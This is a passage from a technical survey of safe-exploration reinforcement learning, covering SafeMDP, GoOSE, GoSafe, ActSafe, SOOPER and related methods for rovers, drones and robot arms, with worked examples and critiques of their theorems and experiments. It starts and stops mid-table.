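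| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without the return condition | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety condition | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action |

The variant without expanders always measured the most uncertain permitted step, which is the selection rule of Schreiter et al. Its slow progress shows that this rule can be a poor way to enlarge a safe set.

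The test shows what each condition is for, but the theorem doesn't cover the test. The team set β = 2 inside a square root, which gives bounds of only 1.41 standard deviations, and certified states without using the Lipschitz constant. They also had to tune the kernel so that the rover would explore safely and reasonably fast.

### Adding a reward

An operator usually wants the rover to reach something interesting, and mapping all the safe ground is only a means to that end. Wachi, Sui and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with SafeExpOpt-MDP, which later work calls SEO. It sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and solves the planning problem twice. The optimistic solution treats uncertain states as safe and gives each state a value V⁺, the total reward the learner could expect from there. The pessimistic solution treats them as unsafe and gives a value V⁻. The learner then moves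 to the permitted state with the highest

V⁻ + η (V⁺ − V⁻)

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose η = 0.5 and the learner can choose between two states. The first is worth 10 in both solutions, and the second is worth 8 if the uncertain states are unsafe but 14 if they are safe. The second scores 11 and wins, because certifying the ground beyond it could pay off.

On simulated Mars terrain, Wachi and colleagues measured a total reward of 36 for SEO, 29 for the method of Moldovan and Abbeel, and 5 for SafeMDP. A learner that knew from the start which states were safe collected 48, and one that also knew the rewards collected 63. On a larger map, SEO collected 67, compared with 78 when safety was known and 458 when everything was known, so most of the loss came from not knowing where the reward was. On random grids, SEO had a small lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method, collecting 0.77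 of the best possible reward against 0.74, with a spread of about 0.2 between runs.

SEO is not guaranteed to find a good policy. It moves towards promising uncertain states but does not deliberately take the measurements that would certify them as safe, so it can end up in a poor region. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, obtained a guarantee by separating safe expansion from optimisation, as StageOpt does. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does, then searches for reward inside it, using upper bounds on the reward to encourage exploration.

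Their theorem counts moves as well as measurements, so the bound for the first stage is multiplied by the diameter, which is the largest number of moves needed to get from one state to another by the shortest route. On an open grid of 40 × 30 squares this is 68 moves, and it may be more if the route has to avoid unsafe ground. After the first stage the policy is near-optimal with high probability, but the theorem doesn't limit how much reward the learner misses before then.

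To shorten the first stage, Wachi and Sui check whether further expansion could be worthwhile. They assign the lowest plausible reward to states already certified as safe and the highest plausible reward to states that may still be safe. If the best plan under these assumptions never leaves the certified region, expansion stops. For example, if the certified region offers at least 0.8 per step indefinitely and the uncertain states offer at most 0.7, exploring them cannot improve the plan. A more practical version also weights uncertain states by their probability of being safe, but it loses the near-optimality guarantee.

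| Method on Mars terrain | Reward, as a share of that with full knowledge |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping with a guarantee | 0.78 |
| SEO | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, full expansion first | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

With β again held constant at 2, none of the methods took an unsafe action. Full expansion earned less reward than SEO, although it has a near-optimality theorem and SEO doesn't, because it spent so much of the run certifying the safety of areas that the reward search didn't need.

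### A wrapper for algorithms that ignore safety

SEO and SNO-MDP each combine safety with one particular way of seeking reward. GoOSE, which Turchetta and colleagues presented in 2019, is the most direct attempt at a general method. It takes an existing algorithm that does not account for safety, called the oracle, and checks whether each of its proposals is safe. The oracle can be any method that picks decisions from a list, such as an optimiser or an active learner. The graph of decisions described earlier specifies which decisions may follow a given decision.

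GoOSE maintains a pessimistic and an optimistic set. A decision x passes the pessimistic test if it meets SafeOpt's condition, ℓₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0, for some z already in the set. It passes the optimistic test if some z satisfies

uₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0

where ε is the accuracy to which the learner is willing to measure q. After each test, GoOSE removes decisions that lack a safe way in or a safe way back. It repeats the test and the removal until the set stops changing. SafeMDP performs only one such step per measurement. In a chain of 100 decisions where each lower bound is high enough to certify the next decision, SafeMDP needs 99 rounds to certify them all, while GoOSE needs one.

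The appendix of the GoOSE paper gives a looser formula than this. It counts a state as reachable if any route leads there, even an unsafe one, so it would admit E in the five-state example. The main text is clearly meant to exclude such states, and SafeMDP's one-step rule does exclude them.

With the two sets in place, GoOSE works as follows:

1. The oracle proposes a decision x* from the optimistic set.
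2. If x* is also in the pessimistic set, the learner tries it and reports the result f(x*) to the oracle.
3. If not, the learner makes one measurement of q at a decision that is already certified, and GoOSE updates both sets.
4. If x* has dropped out of the optimistic set, GoOSE rules it out and asks the oracle for another proposal. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

Suppose L = 2, ε = 0.1, and the oracle proposes a decision 0.3 away from a certified decision z. The bounds on q(z) are 0.2 and 1.0. The pessimistic test reaches a distance of 0.1 from z and the optimistic test reaches 0.45, so the proposal is undecided. If further readings narrow the bounds to 0.7 and 0.78, the pessimistic test reaches 0.35 and the learner may try the proposal. If they narrow to 0.3 and 0.38 instead, the optimistic test reaches only 0.14, and GoOSE rules the proposal out unless another decision could still certify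 it.

A ruled-out decision isn't necessarily unsafe. In the earlier SafeOpt example, GoOSE would measure up to the edge of the dip, then also rule out the safe region beyond it.

### Choosing what to measure

GoOSE saves effort mainly in the measurement in step 3. SafeMDP explores the whole boundary of the safe set, whereas GoOSE prioritises the part that matters for the current proposal.

GoOSE first lists its targets, the decisions in the optimistic set that the pessimistic test has not yet certified. It then ranks them with a heuristic. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking highest the targets with the shortest path to x* through the optimistic set. GoOSE then looks for certified decisions whose intervals are still wider than ε and whose upper bounds are high enough that measuring them could immediately certify a top-ranked target. If there are none, it moves to the next rank. Of the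 decisions it finds, it measures the one with the widest interval.

If the proposal lies to the north of a rover, for example, GoOSE measures along the northern edge of the known ground and can skip the southern edge. If the heuristic ranks all targets equally, GoOSE selects measurements the same way SafeMDP does.

### What the theorem and corollary guarantee

The theorem makes the same assumptions as SafeMDP's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every decision the learner visits is then safe. After at most t* measurements of q, the sets satisfy

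reachable with accuracy ε ⊆ optimistic set ⊆ pessimistic set ⊆ reachable with perfect accuracy

The middle relation holds because the optimistic test subtracts ε from the upper bound, even though an optimistic set would normally be the larger of the two. GoOSE stops measuring a decision z once its interval is no wider than ε, and after that uₜ(z) − ε is at most ℓₜ(z). Any decision that passes the optimistic test through z therefore also passes the pessimistic test, and no proposal remains undecided. The argument doesn't depend on the order of the measurements, so the theorem holds for every heuristic.

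The corollary shows that if the oracle's proposals depend only on the data, then apart from at most t* safety measurements, it behaves as if it had been given a fixed set of safe decisions at the start. This set includes every decision reachable with accuracy ε. An optimiser with no regret in the long run therefore still has none relative to the best decision in this set.

This is close to a general recipe for the transfer, but the oracle must be able to choose from an arbitrary, shrinking list of decisions, and its own guarantee must hold on such a list. Standard Bayesian optimisation methods can do this. A neural-network policy that outputs motor commands does not choose from a list of states, so GoOSE cannot wrap it directly.

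GoOSE's worst-case bound t* has the same form as SafeMDP's. A poor heuristic or an unlucky series of proposals could still force GoOSE to explore everything, so the evidence that it needs fewer measurements comes from experiments.

### How GoOSE performed

For Bayesian optimisation, the team tested GoOSE on 40 random functions in one dimension and 10 in two, with GP-UCB as the oracle. GP-UCB tries the decision with the highest upper bound on f. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's or StageOpt's, and its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where more of the safe set's boundary is irrelevant to the optimum. The same function served as objective and constraint, so the best decision was also the safest. This favours a method that avoids exploring the boundary, and the result may not carry over to problems where the optimum lies close to the safety limit.

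In the second group of tests, the algorithms had to find a safe path from a start to a goal in 800 generated grid worlds with sides of 20 to 90 squares. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP to find a first path.

They then used terrain from 16 locations on Mars, with maps of 100 to 150 squares per side and 10-metre squares. Four pairs of start and goal on each map gave 64 scenarios. The table gives averages relative to SafeMDP, whose result is set to 100%.

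| Mars terrain | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but its exploration route cost about 18 times as much as SEO's. For a rover that measures slopes as it drives, the cost of the route may well matter more than the number of measurements. Turchetta and colleagues point out that GoOSE's heuristic could be made to penalise distant targets, but they did not test this. SEO took almost 14 times as long as GoOSE to compute each step, and it may fail to find a path that exists.

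The theorem doesn't cover any of these results. The team set β = 3 throughout and used the confidence bounds directly in place of the Lipschitz constant. Under the paper's definition of the bounds, this means three standard deviations, but the theorem uses the square root of β, which would make it 1.73. The paper attributes the value to the SafeMDP paper, which used 2. Turchetta and colleagues state that the choice ensures safety in practice, but they don't report the number of violations in their results.

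For the Mars tests, the team also fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each map, including places the rover might not be able to visit safely. They suggest that satellite images could supply such data. This is reasonable for Mars, but many other systems have no equivalent.

The path-finding experiments did not test the return condition, because in both the grid worlds and the Mars terrain a move was exactly as safe in one direction as in the other. Any safe route to a place was therefore also a safe route back, and a state like C could not occur. SafeMDP's crater test is still the best evidence for the return condition. The path-finding experiments also had a fixed goal, so they did not involve an oracle. GoOSE's ability to wrap an existing algorithm has therefore been used only in Bayesian optimisation, with one oracle.

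### Where these methods stop working

All these methods need a finite list of states, and their bounds grow with the number of reachable states. A Mars map with 150 squares per side has 22,500 states, which is manageable, but a robot arm with seven joints, each with ten possible angles and ten possible speeds, has 10¹⁴.

They also need a graded measurement of safety. The rover can infer something about the ground nearby from a slope of 15°, and a slope of 22° indicates that the limit is close. A cliff or a sharp rock gives no such warning, and Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude hazards of this kind. Sensing ahead makes the task easier. In one of their tests, Wachi and Sui let the learner observe the safety of neighbouring squares as well as its own.

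The strongest assumption is that every action has one known outcome. Turchetta and colleagues defend it in the SafeMDP paper by moving all the uncertainty into the constraint function. The rover's map treats every square as accessible, and a climb that might fail counts as unsafe. This works as long as the rover moves as commanded on safe ground. If its wheels slip and it ends up one square to the left, a planned return route may no longer be available, and the difficulties that Moldovan and Abbeel identified arise again. When the learner does not know the dynamics, it can satisfy the return condition only by planning a way back that works for every outcome that is plausible under its model. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) does this by restricting exploration to states from which a safe backup strategy is available.

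## Reinforcement learning when the dynamics are unknown

SafeMDP and GoOSE need to know in advance where every action leads. A robot that is new, worn or carrying an unfamiliar load lacks reliable knowledge of this, so it has to learn what its actions do while avoiding the dangerous ones. One of the two main approaches, policy search, does not model the dynamics. It treats a whole episode under one controller as a single trial, so safe Bayesian optimisation applies almost unchanged. The other approach, model-based learning, learns the dynamics and allows a policy only if it would be safe under every version of the dynamics that still fits the data.

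### A five-second flight as one trial

Berkenkamp and colleagues used policy search on a small commercial quadrotor. They had no model of its dynamics, partly because the manufacturer's on-board controller was proprietary. They tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and its speed in one horizontal direction. Separate controllers handled height, heading and the other horizontal direction. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre. Each flight received a single score that penalised position error, motion and control effort.

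A flight counted as safe if its score stayed above a threshold, on the grounds that an unstable flight would score badly. The threshold has to lie somewhat below the score of the seed controller, since otherwise no neighbouring setting could qualify. (The printed formula puts it 5% above the seed's score, which would make the seed itself unsafe.)

The list of decisions contained 10,000 pairs of gains, including positive ones that would certainly have crashed the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with one of these, because the model was most uncertain there. The safe version started from a stable but sluggish controller and first tried settings very close to it. It then took larger steps to expand the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. In 30 flights it tried no unsafe setting, and the final controller was faster and smoother than the first. The method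 worked in practice, but the flights did not test the theorem, because the team chose the kernel by hand and set β = 2.

### Taking over in the middle of a trial

SafeOpt cannot reach a safe region surrounded by unsafe decisions. It assumes that nobody can stop a trial once it has started. But a robot's run lasts several seconds, and another controller can take over before anything breaks.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to try controllers that the model cannot certify. Their constraint function q is the smallest safety margin at any moment of the run, such as the closest distance to an obstacle. Their safe set contains pairs of a controller and a starting state. A pair belongs to the set if the controller would keep the robot safe from that state, so the set also records which fallback policy works where. GoSafe has three stages:

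1. It searches for better controllers from the normal starting state, as SafeOpt does.
2. It starts certified controllers from other states, to learn where each of them can recover.
3. It tries controllers outside the safe set. If the robot reaches the edge of the region where a fallback policy works, the fallback takes over. If the run ends without a takeover, the new controller joins the safe set and the first stage resumes around it.

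On a Furuta pendulum with two gains to tune, GoSafe ran 20 trials in its first stage and 100 in its second, and its third stage then found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller. Most trials in the third stage ended in a takeover, but the pole never fell. A rival method that only discourages violations found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed over 100 extra trials.

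The theorem guarantees that GoSafe finds the best controller only if that controller's whole path stays inside the region where a fallback policy works. If a safe controller passes through unfamiliar states on its way to the target, the fallback policy will take over every time.

GoSafe explores a grid over the state space, which becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes the second stage. If a controller has taken the robot safely from the start through some state x, it is also safe to switch to that controller at x, because what happens next depends only on the current state. Each safe run therefore provides a fallback for every state recorded along the way.

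During a risky trial, the algorithm compares the current state x with each recorded state xₛ and its controller aₛ. The trial may continue as long as some recorded pair satisfies

ℓ(aₛ) ≥ L·(distance from x to xₛ + Ξ)

Here ℓ(aₛ) is the lower bound on the safety margin of that controller's run, L limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If ℓ(aₛ) = 10 cm, L = 2 and Ξ = 1 cm, the trial may continue while the state is within 4 cm of the recorded state. Beyond that distance, the fallback with the largest remaining margin takes over unless another recorded state is close enough.

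Switching to a fallback controller during a run works for a constraint such as distance to a wall, but not for a limit on total cost. If the limit is 10, a new controller might accumulate a cost of 8 before the switch and the fallback another 5. Each amount is under the limit, but the total is 13. Sukhija and colleagues therefore exclude accumulated costs, so GoSafeOpt cannot enforce a CMDP budget.

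They tested the algorithm on a robot arm with seven joints, controlling the position and velocity of its hand.

| Task | Parameters tuned | Runs and trials | Safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position, simulated | 2 | 20 runs of 200 | 99.9% |
| Follow a path, simulated | 4 | 20 runs of 200 | 100% |
| Follow a path near a wall, real arm | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | 100% |

In the first task, GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score from an exhaustive search, while SafeOpt barely improved on its seed. The few failures occurred in the ordinary SafeOpt stage, not during the trials with a fallback. On the real arm, the controller GoSafeOpt found tracked the path better than the manufacturer's. Its stiffness in two directions was 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, the highest the team allowed, so a stiffer controller might have done better.

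### Why policy search stops at a few parameters

None of these tests tuned more than four parameters. The quadrotor's 10,000 decisions come from 100 values for each of two gains. At the same resolution, four gains give 100 million combinations and ten give 10²⁰. Some versions of SafeOpt avoid a fixed grid, but they still need trials near every region they certify. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and one trial certifies everything within 0.1 of it in every parameter. Covering the whole range then takes 25 trials for two parameters and almost 10 million for ten. An optimiser can leave much of that range unexplored, but it still has to find a certified path to the optimum.

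Neural networks also lack a useful distance between policies. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections does not change a network's behaviour, but it can change the parameters so much that a kernel on them would treat the two identical policies as unrelated.

Policy search also discards most of the data. The quadrotor took about 350 control steps in each flight, but the optimiser received only one number from each flight. A model of the dynamics can learn from all 350 steps, and what it learns applies to any policy that visits similar states, however many parameters the policy has.

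### How small prediction errors grow

The price of a dynamics model is that the safety of a policy depends on a long chain of predictions. Suppose each prediction of the next state may be wrong by 0.01, and the system multiplies any existing deviation by a factor a at every step. The largest possible error then follows

eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + 0.01

starting from e₀ = 0.

| Factor a | Error after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
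|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With a factor of 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, but with a factor of 1.2 it grows exponentially. A better model then helps little, since halving the one-step error delays the total from reaching 1.87 by less than four steps.

Policy search avoids chaining predictions together, but the outcome of a run can still be sensitive to small changes in the state. In GoSafeOpt, the Lipschitz constant L must cover the effect of a changed starting state on the rest of the run. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step for 20 steps, a small initial difference becomes about 38 times as large, and L may have to be that large too.

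The factor also depends on the controller. A falling pole accelerates away from upright, but a good controller pushes it back, so the pole and controller together may have a factor below 1. A stabilising controller therefore also makes the system easier to predict.

### Certifying a region by stability

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues define safety in terms of stability in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). A state counts as safe if the controller brings the system from there to a chosen resting point, such as a pendulum standing upright. The set of all such states is the region of attraction.

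The learner certifies part of this region with a Lyapunov function v, an energy-like measure that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Suppose v decreases at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the resting point. A system that starts in this set of states then can't leave it, because leaving would require v to rise. The learner doesn't know the next state exactly, but its confidence bounds on the dynamics limit how high v could be there. It looks for the largest c for which v decreases even in the worst case those bounds allow.

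For example, let x be the deviation from the resting point and v(x) = |x|. Suppose the model predicts a next deviation of 0.8x, with an error of up to 0.1x². The worst case is smaller than |x| when |x| is below 2, so the learner can certify that range. If new data halve the maximum error, the certified range extends to 4.

Inside the certified region, the learner may also take actions its current policy would not choose, if every plausible next state is still in the region. It takes the most uncertain such action and uses the result to update the model, improve the policy and enlarge the region. The paper proves that if the noise is well behaved and the RKHS norm of the model error has a known bound, then with high probability the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and exploration never leaves it. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*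 (2016), an earlier paper, gives a similar safety result for a learner that starts with an approximate model and a matching Lyapunov function.

As in SafeOpt, the learner explores everything it could certify at accuracy ε, but here the choice of v limits that set. If v measures distance from the resting point, the certified region is always a ball, so in a long, narrow region of attraction the learner can certify at most the largest ball around that point that fits inside.

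As and colleagues raise the more practical objection that the method assumes the learner can request a measurement at any state and action, as in a simulator. A real robot has to get to that state first, like the rover that must drive to its next measurement.

### Plans that end somewhere safe

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, certify plans instead. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. Their method predicts a set of possible states for each step of the plan. Every set must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie entirely within a region where a fallback policy is trusted to keep the system safe.

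If the learner later cannot find a new plan that meets these conditions, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the fallback policy. Every action therefore has a safe continuation before the learner takes it. This extends SafeMDP's return condition to uncertain dynamics by replacing each state on the way back with a set of possible states.

Growing prediction errors limit how long such a plan can be. Suppose the trusted region extends 0.5 from its centre in each direction and the plan aims for the centre. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies earlier errors by 1.2, all possible final states lie inside the region only if the plan has at most 13 steps. Deciding in advance how to correct deviations can lower this factor and allow longer plans.

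According to As and colleagues, these methods are safe during learning, but they are not guaranteed to find a good policy and take a lot of computation to run in real time.

### Safety filters and the data they never collect

A safety filter can be added to almost any learning algorithm. The algorithm proposes an action, and the filter checks whether the system could remain safe afterwards. If not, the filter substitutes another action, often the closest one that passes the check. Many filters rely on constraints designed by engineers. In 2022, Curi, Lederer and colleagues proposed confidence-based filters, which instead use confidence bounds on learned dynamics.

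An objection from As and colleagues is that a filter can keep the learner safe but make its exploration arbitrarily bad. A learner that only seeks reward may, like Safe-UCB, settle for a modest reward inside the certified region and never take the measurements that would enlarge that region.

The objection applies only to filters with no rule for collecting data about safety. GoOSE also blocks proposals it hasn't certified as safe, but it then takes measurements that could settle whether each one is safe. A filter that did something similar could avoid the problem, though with unknown dynamics it would also have to plan a safe way to take those measurements.

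### ActSafe's set of safe policies

ActSafe, the algorithm in *ACTSAFE*, combines a learned model with deliberate expansion. It runs episodes of T steps, in which the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The reward and cost functions are known, so ActSafe has to learn only the dynamics f. In SafeMDP, by contrast, the dynamics are known and the algorithm has to learn which of the rover's moves are safe.

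A policy π is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a budget C. ActSafe starts with at least one policy known to meet the budget, and keeps a set of plausible models, which contains every function that has stayed within all the confidence bounds so far. The pessimistic cost Pₙ(π) is the highest expected total cost that π would have under any of these models. The safe set after n episodes is then

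Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ together with all π for which some π′ in Sₙ₋₁ satisfies Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ C

This has the same structure as SafeOpt's rule. The pessimistic cost replaces the lower bound on q, and the policy distance D replaces the Lipschitz constant times the distance between two decisions. If Δ is the difference between the actions of the two policies in the current state, D is the average over runs of π′ of the sum, over all T steps, of

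min(L_c·Δ, 2c_max) + T·c_max·min(L_f·Δ/σ, 1)

where c_max is the highest possible cost of a step, and L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The first part covers the immediate cost of choosing a different action. The second covers its effect on the rest of the episode, and it is small if the action shifts the next state by much less than the noise does.

Suppose T = 20, σ = 0.1, and c_max and both Lipschitz constants equal 1. Two policies whose actions always differ by 0.001 are then a distance of about 4 apart. With a budget of 5, the learner could use a known policy to certify the other only if the known policy's pessimistic cost were below 1. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the same difference in actions gives a distance of about 10,000, ten times the highest possible cost of an episode. The learner also cannot calculate D exactly, because the average depends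 on the true dynamics.

During the expansion phase, ActSafe ignores the reward. It picks the pair of certified policy and plausible model with the largest expected sum of model uncertainty along the run. It uses an optimistic model to find informative runs, but still chooses only among policies certified under the pessimistic cost. After a set number of episodes, it switches to the reward and picks the certified policy with the best worst-case return.

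### What the theorem costs for long episodes

If the dynamics have a bounded RKHS norm and the other assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected total cost within the budget. The theorem also bounds the length of the expansion phase. It is enough to run n* episodes, where n* is the smallest number that satisfies

n* / (γ β⁴) ≥ K (H + 1) T⁶ / ε²

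Here γ is the information gain, β is the multiplier of the confidence bounds, and K collects constants that depend on the noise, the number of state variables and the largest possible cost and reward. The final policy is then within ε of the best policy that a learner could certify in H rounds of expansion if it knew each policy's cost to within ε.

As and colleagues describe this as the first result to combine safety with a bound on the number of episodes for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. The bound, like SafeOpt's, is no use for planning an experiment. For T = 20 and ε = 1, the factor T⁶/ε² is already 64 million, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 64.

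The bound does not grow exponentially with T because the dynamics are noisy. If two models' predictions differ by much less than σ, they give almost the same distribution of next states, so their expected future costs are similar. The difference in total cost is at most T²·c_max times the one-step error divided by σ. For T = 20, c_max = 1, an error of 0.01 and σ = 1, this bound is 4. For σ = 0.1 it is 40, which is uninformative because the total cost cannot exceed 20.

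### From Gaussian processes to camera images

The practical version of ActSafe drops the policy distance and accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the budget, using only the latest confidence bounds. The resulting safe set is not always smaller and more cautious, although the paper presents it that way, because a policy may qualify even if it is far from every policy in the old set. The safety argument still holds, since the true cost cannot exceed the worst plausible cost if the true dynamics are among the plausible models. A policy unlike any the learner has tried can qualify if it stays in familiar states, which is not possible with policy search.

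With Gaussian process models, As and colleagues tested ActSafe for ten episodes each on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. It incurred no safety cost during learning. A version that planned with only the mean prediction was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without a safety rule. ActSafe's final reward was somewhat lower than that of either method because of its caution.

For camera images, the team used an ensemble of neural networks as the model and a policy with 750,000 parameters. They estimated the pessimistic cost by adding a penalty for disagreement within the ensemble, with a weight they chose by hand. The theorem does not cover this version. For the first 200,000 steps of each run, the team also collected data without enforcing safety, because an untrained network cannot make useful predictions. These steps made up 4% of the run's 5 million, or 200 episodes.

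After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the cost limit far less than the other methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, another learner that models the environment but enforces the cost limit less strictly. In harder versions of three tasks, where the robot received little or no reward until it neared its goal, ActSafe did much better than a learner that explored only for reward, and exceeded the limit just once in one task.

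On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, the safety constraint even seemed to help. ActSafe learned a good policy after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX failed after 1 million but succeeded after 1.25 million. The team attributes this difference to ActSafe having less to explore.

A warm-up that ignores safety would be unacceptable on a real machine, but training in a simulator could replace it. The team trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one version of a task, then changed the motor and the floor's damping. ActSafe stayed safe after the change when it used its pessimism and cautious optimiser, but not always without them.

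### What a budget on average cost allows

ActSafe's theorem is about the expected cost per episode, which is a weaker requirement than SafeOpt's that every trial be safe. In Safety Gym, the budget was 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step of one episode in 40 could still meet this budget, as long as the other episodes are safe. The cost estimates were averages over 50 episodes, so they would not show whether this had happened.

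A smaller budget brings the two requirements closer. If every collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, the probability of any collision in an episode is at most 1%. Over 500 episodes, this still allows five collisions on average, whereas SafeOpt's δ limits the probability of any violation in the whole run.

When the budget is zero and costs are never negative, the expected-cost requirement means that the policy must incur no cost, with probability one. The pendulum experiment used a zero budget, with a cost whenever the pendulum turned too fast. But the theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and could push the pendulum over any speed limit with some small probability, so no policy can meet a budget of exactly zero under the theorem's assumptions.

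### The safe region and the model limit each other

Expansion eventually stops, even with unlimited data. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) analyse where it stops if the constraint must hold at every step, forever. They assume noise-free dynamics and use an uncertain model that lists, for each state and action, all the next states that are still possible.

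A feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs that the learner can stay in permanently. Every state in it satisfies the constraint, and every possible next state also has at least one action in the zone. Unlike SafeMDP's return condition, a feasible zone need not include a way back to the seeds. A rover could enter a crater if it could stay there safely forever. Yang and colleagues can allow this because they assume each new run may begin in any state.

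Their algorithm, SEE, alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from the whole zone to shorten the lists of possible next states. Inside the zone, each list shrinks to the one true next state. Outside it, a Lipschitz constant L rules out next states that are too far from the measured ones. For example, suppose L = 2 and an action inside the zone leads to position 5. An action at distance 1 from it must then lead to a position between 3 and 7. If the original list held the whole numbers from 1 to 9, this removes four of them, whereas L = 4 would remove none because it allows every position from 1 to 9.

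The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise, so with finitely many states and actions, the process ends at an equilibrium. At that point, no larger zone is feasible under the model, and no data from the zone can improve the model.

This equilibrium need not be unique. The largest zone that is feasible under the true dynamics, paired with the model learned from complete data on that zone, is also an equilibrium, but a learner that starts with a small zone may stop at a much smaller one. In a simulated task of pushing a mass along a line, SEE explored all of the true zone when it began with exact knowledge of a moderately large area around the resting point, but only 0.4% of the zone when that area was smaller.

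The value of L matters just as much:

| Task | L | Share of the true feasible zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 1.73 (exact) | 100% |
| Mass on a line | 1.90 | 100% |
| Mass on a line | 2.00 | 1.1% |
| Mass on a line | 2.50 | 0.8% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 8.6% |

An overestimate of 10% did no harm in the first task, but one of 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. The pendulum's shortfall may come partly from an approximation. Finding every next state that is inconsistent with the data is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm removes only those with an obvious conflict. In a third task, steering a unicycle around an obstacle, SEE explored 96% of the true zone without exact knowledge of any area. None of the runs violated a constraint.

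When the true constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a value of L that is too high and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never below the true value. They also describe a way to estimate the constant from existing data. Lowering L on a real system has the same drawback as tuning β, since the first clear sign that L is too low could be an unsafe transition.

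## Computable substitutes for the worst case in deep reinforcement learning

ActSafe certifies a policy by its expected cost under the worst plausible model, which is generally intractable to find. Even a program that tries only the two ends of the range of plausible next states at each step has to check about a million paths for a run of 20 steps and about 10³⁰ for a run of 100. It may still miss the worst case, because the most harmful next state can lie between the two ends. ActSafe's version for camera images avoided this search by using a hand-weighted penalty, which ActSafe's theorem does not cover.

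Two newer algorithms replace the worst case with computable substitutes that have their own theorems. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, which adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost and switches to a fallback policy when the budget is at risk. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes SBSRL, which randomly samples a finite number of models and requires the policy to be safe under all of them. The two papers share four authors.

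### SOOPER's charge for uncertainty

SOOPER predicts costs with the model's mean alone, as if it were correct, but adds a charge wherever the model is uncertain. For a state s and a proposed action a, it calculates the expected total of

c(sₖ, aₖ) + λ·u(sₖ, aₖ)

over a run that starts with a and follows the fallback policy from then on. Here c is the cost of a step, and u is the size of the model's standard deviation for the next state. A discount ρ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. The total, Q(s, a), is a pessimistic cost for trying a once and then being careful.

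If the model is calibrated, Q is at least as high as the worst plausible cost when the weight is

λ = c̄ · ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + √d) · β/σ

where d is the number of state variables, β the multiplier of the confidence bounds and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The constant c̄ is the larger of the highest possible cost of a step and the kernel's highest value. As in ActSafe's theorem, a prediction error that is small compared with the noise has little effect, and the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) limits how much future cost it can change.

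Calculating Q means evaluating one policy in one model, which is a routine task in reinforcement learning. But the penalty for model uncertainty can be large. With ρ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 3, σ = 0.1 and c̄ = 1, λ is 8,910. A model uncertainty of only 0.0001 then adds 0.89 to the cost of every step, although the true cost of a step cannot exceed 1. Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting in their experiments. On a cart-pole task, higher values kept the cost within the budget more consistently but gave less reward.

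### When the fallback policy takes over

Before each step t, SOOPER takes the learner's proposed action only if

cost so far + ρᵗ·Q(sₜ, aₜ) < C

where C is the budget for the whole run. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. The table follows a short run with a budget of 5, ignoring the discount.

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted cost of the action, then the fallback | Charge for uncertainty | Total | Who acts |
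|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | Learner |
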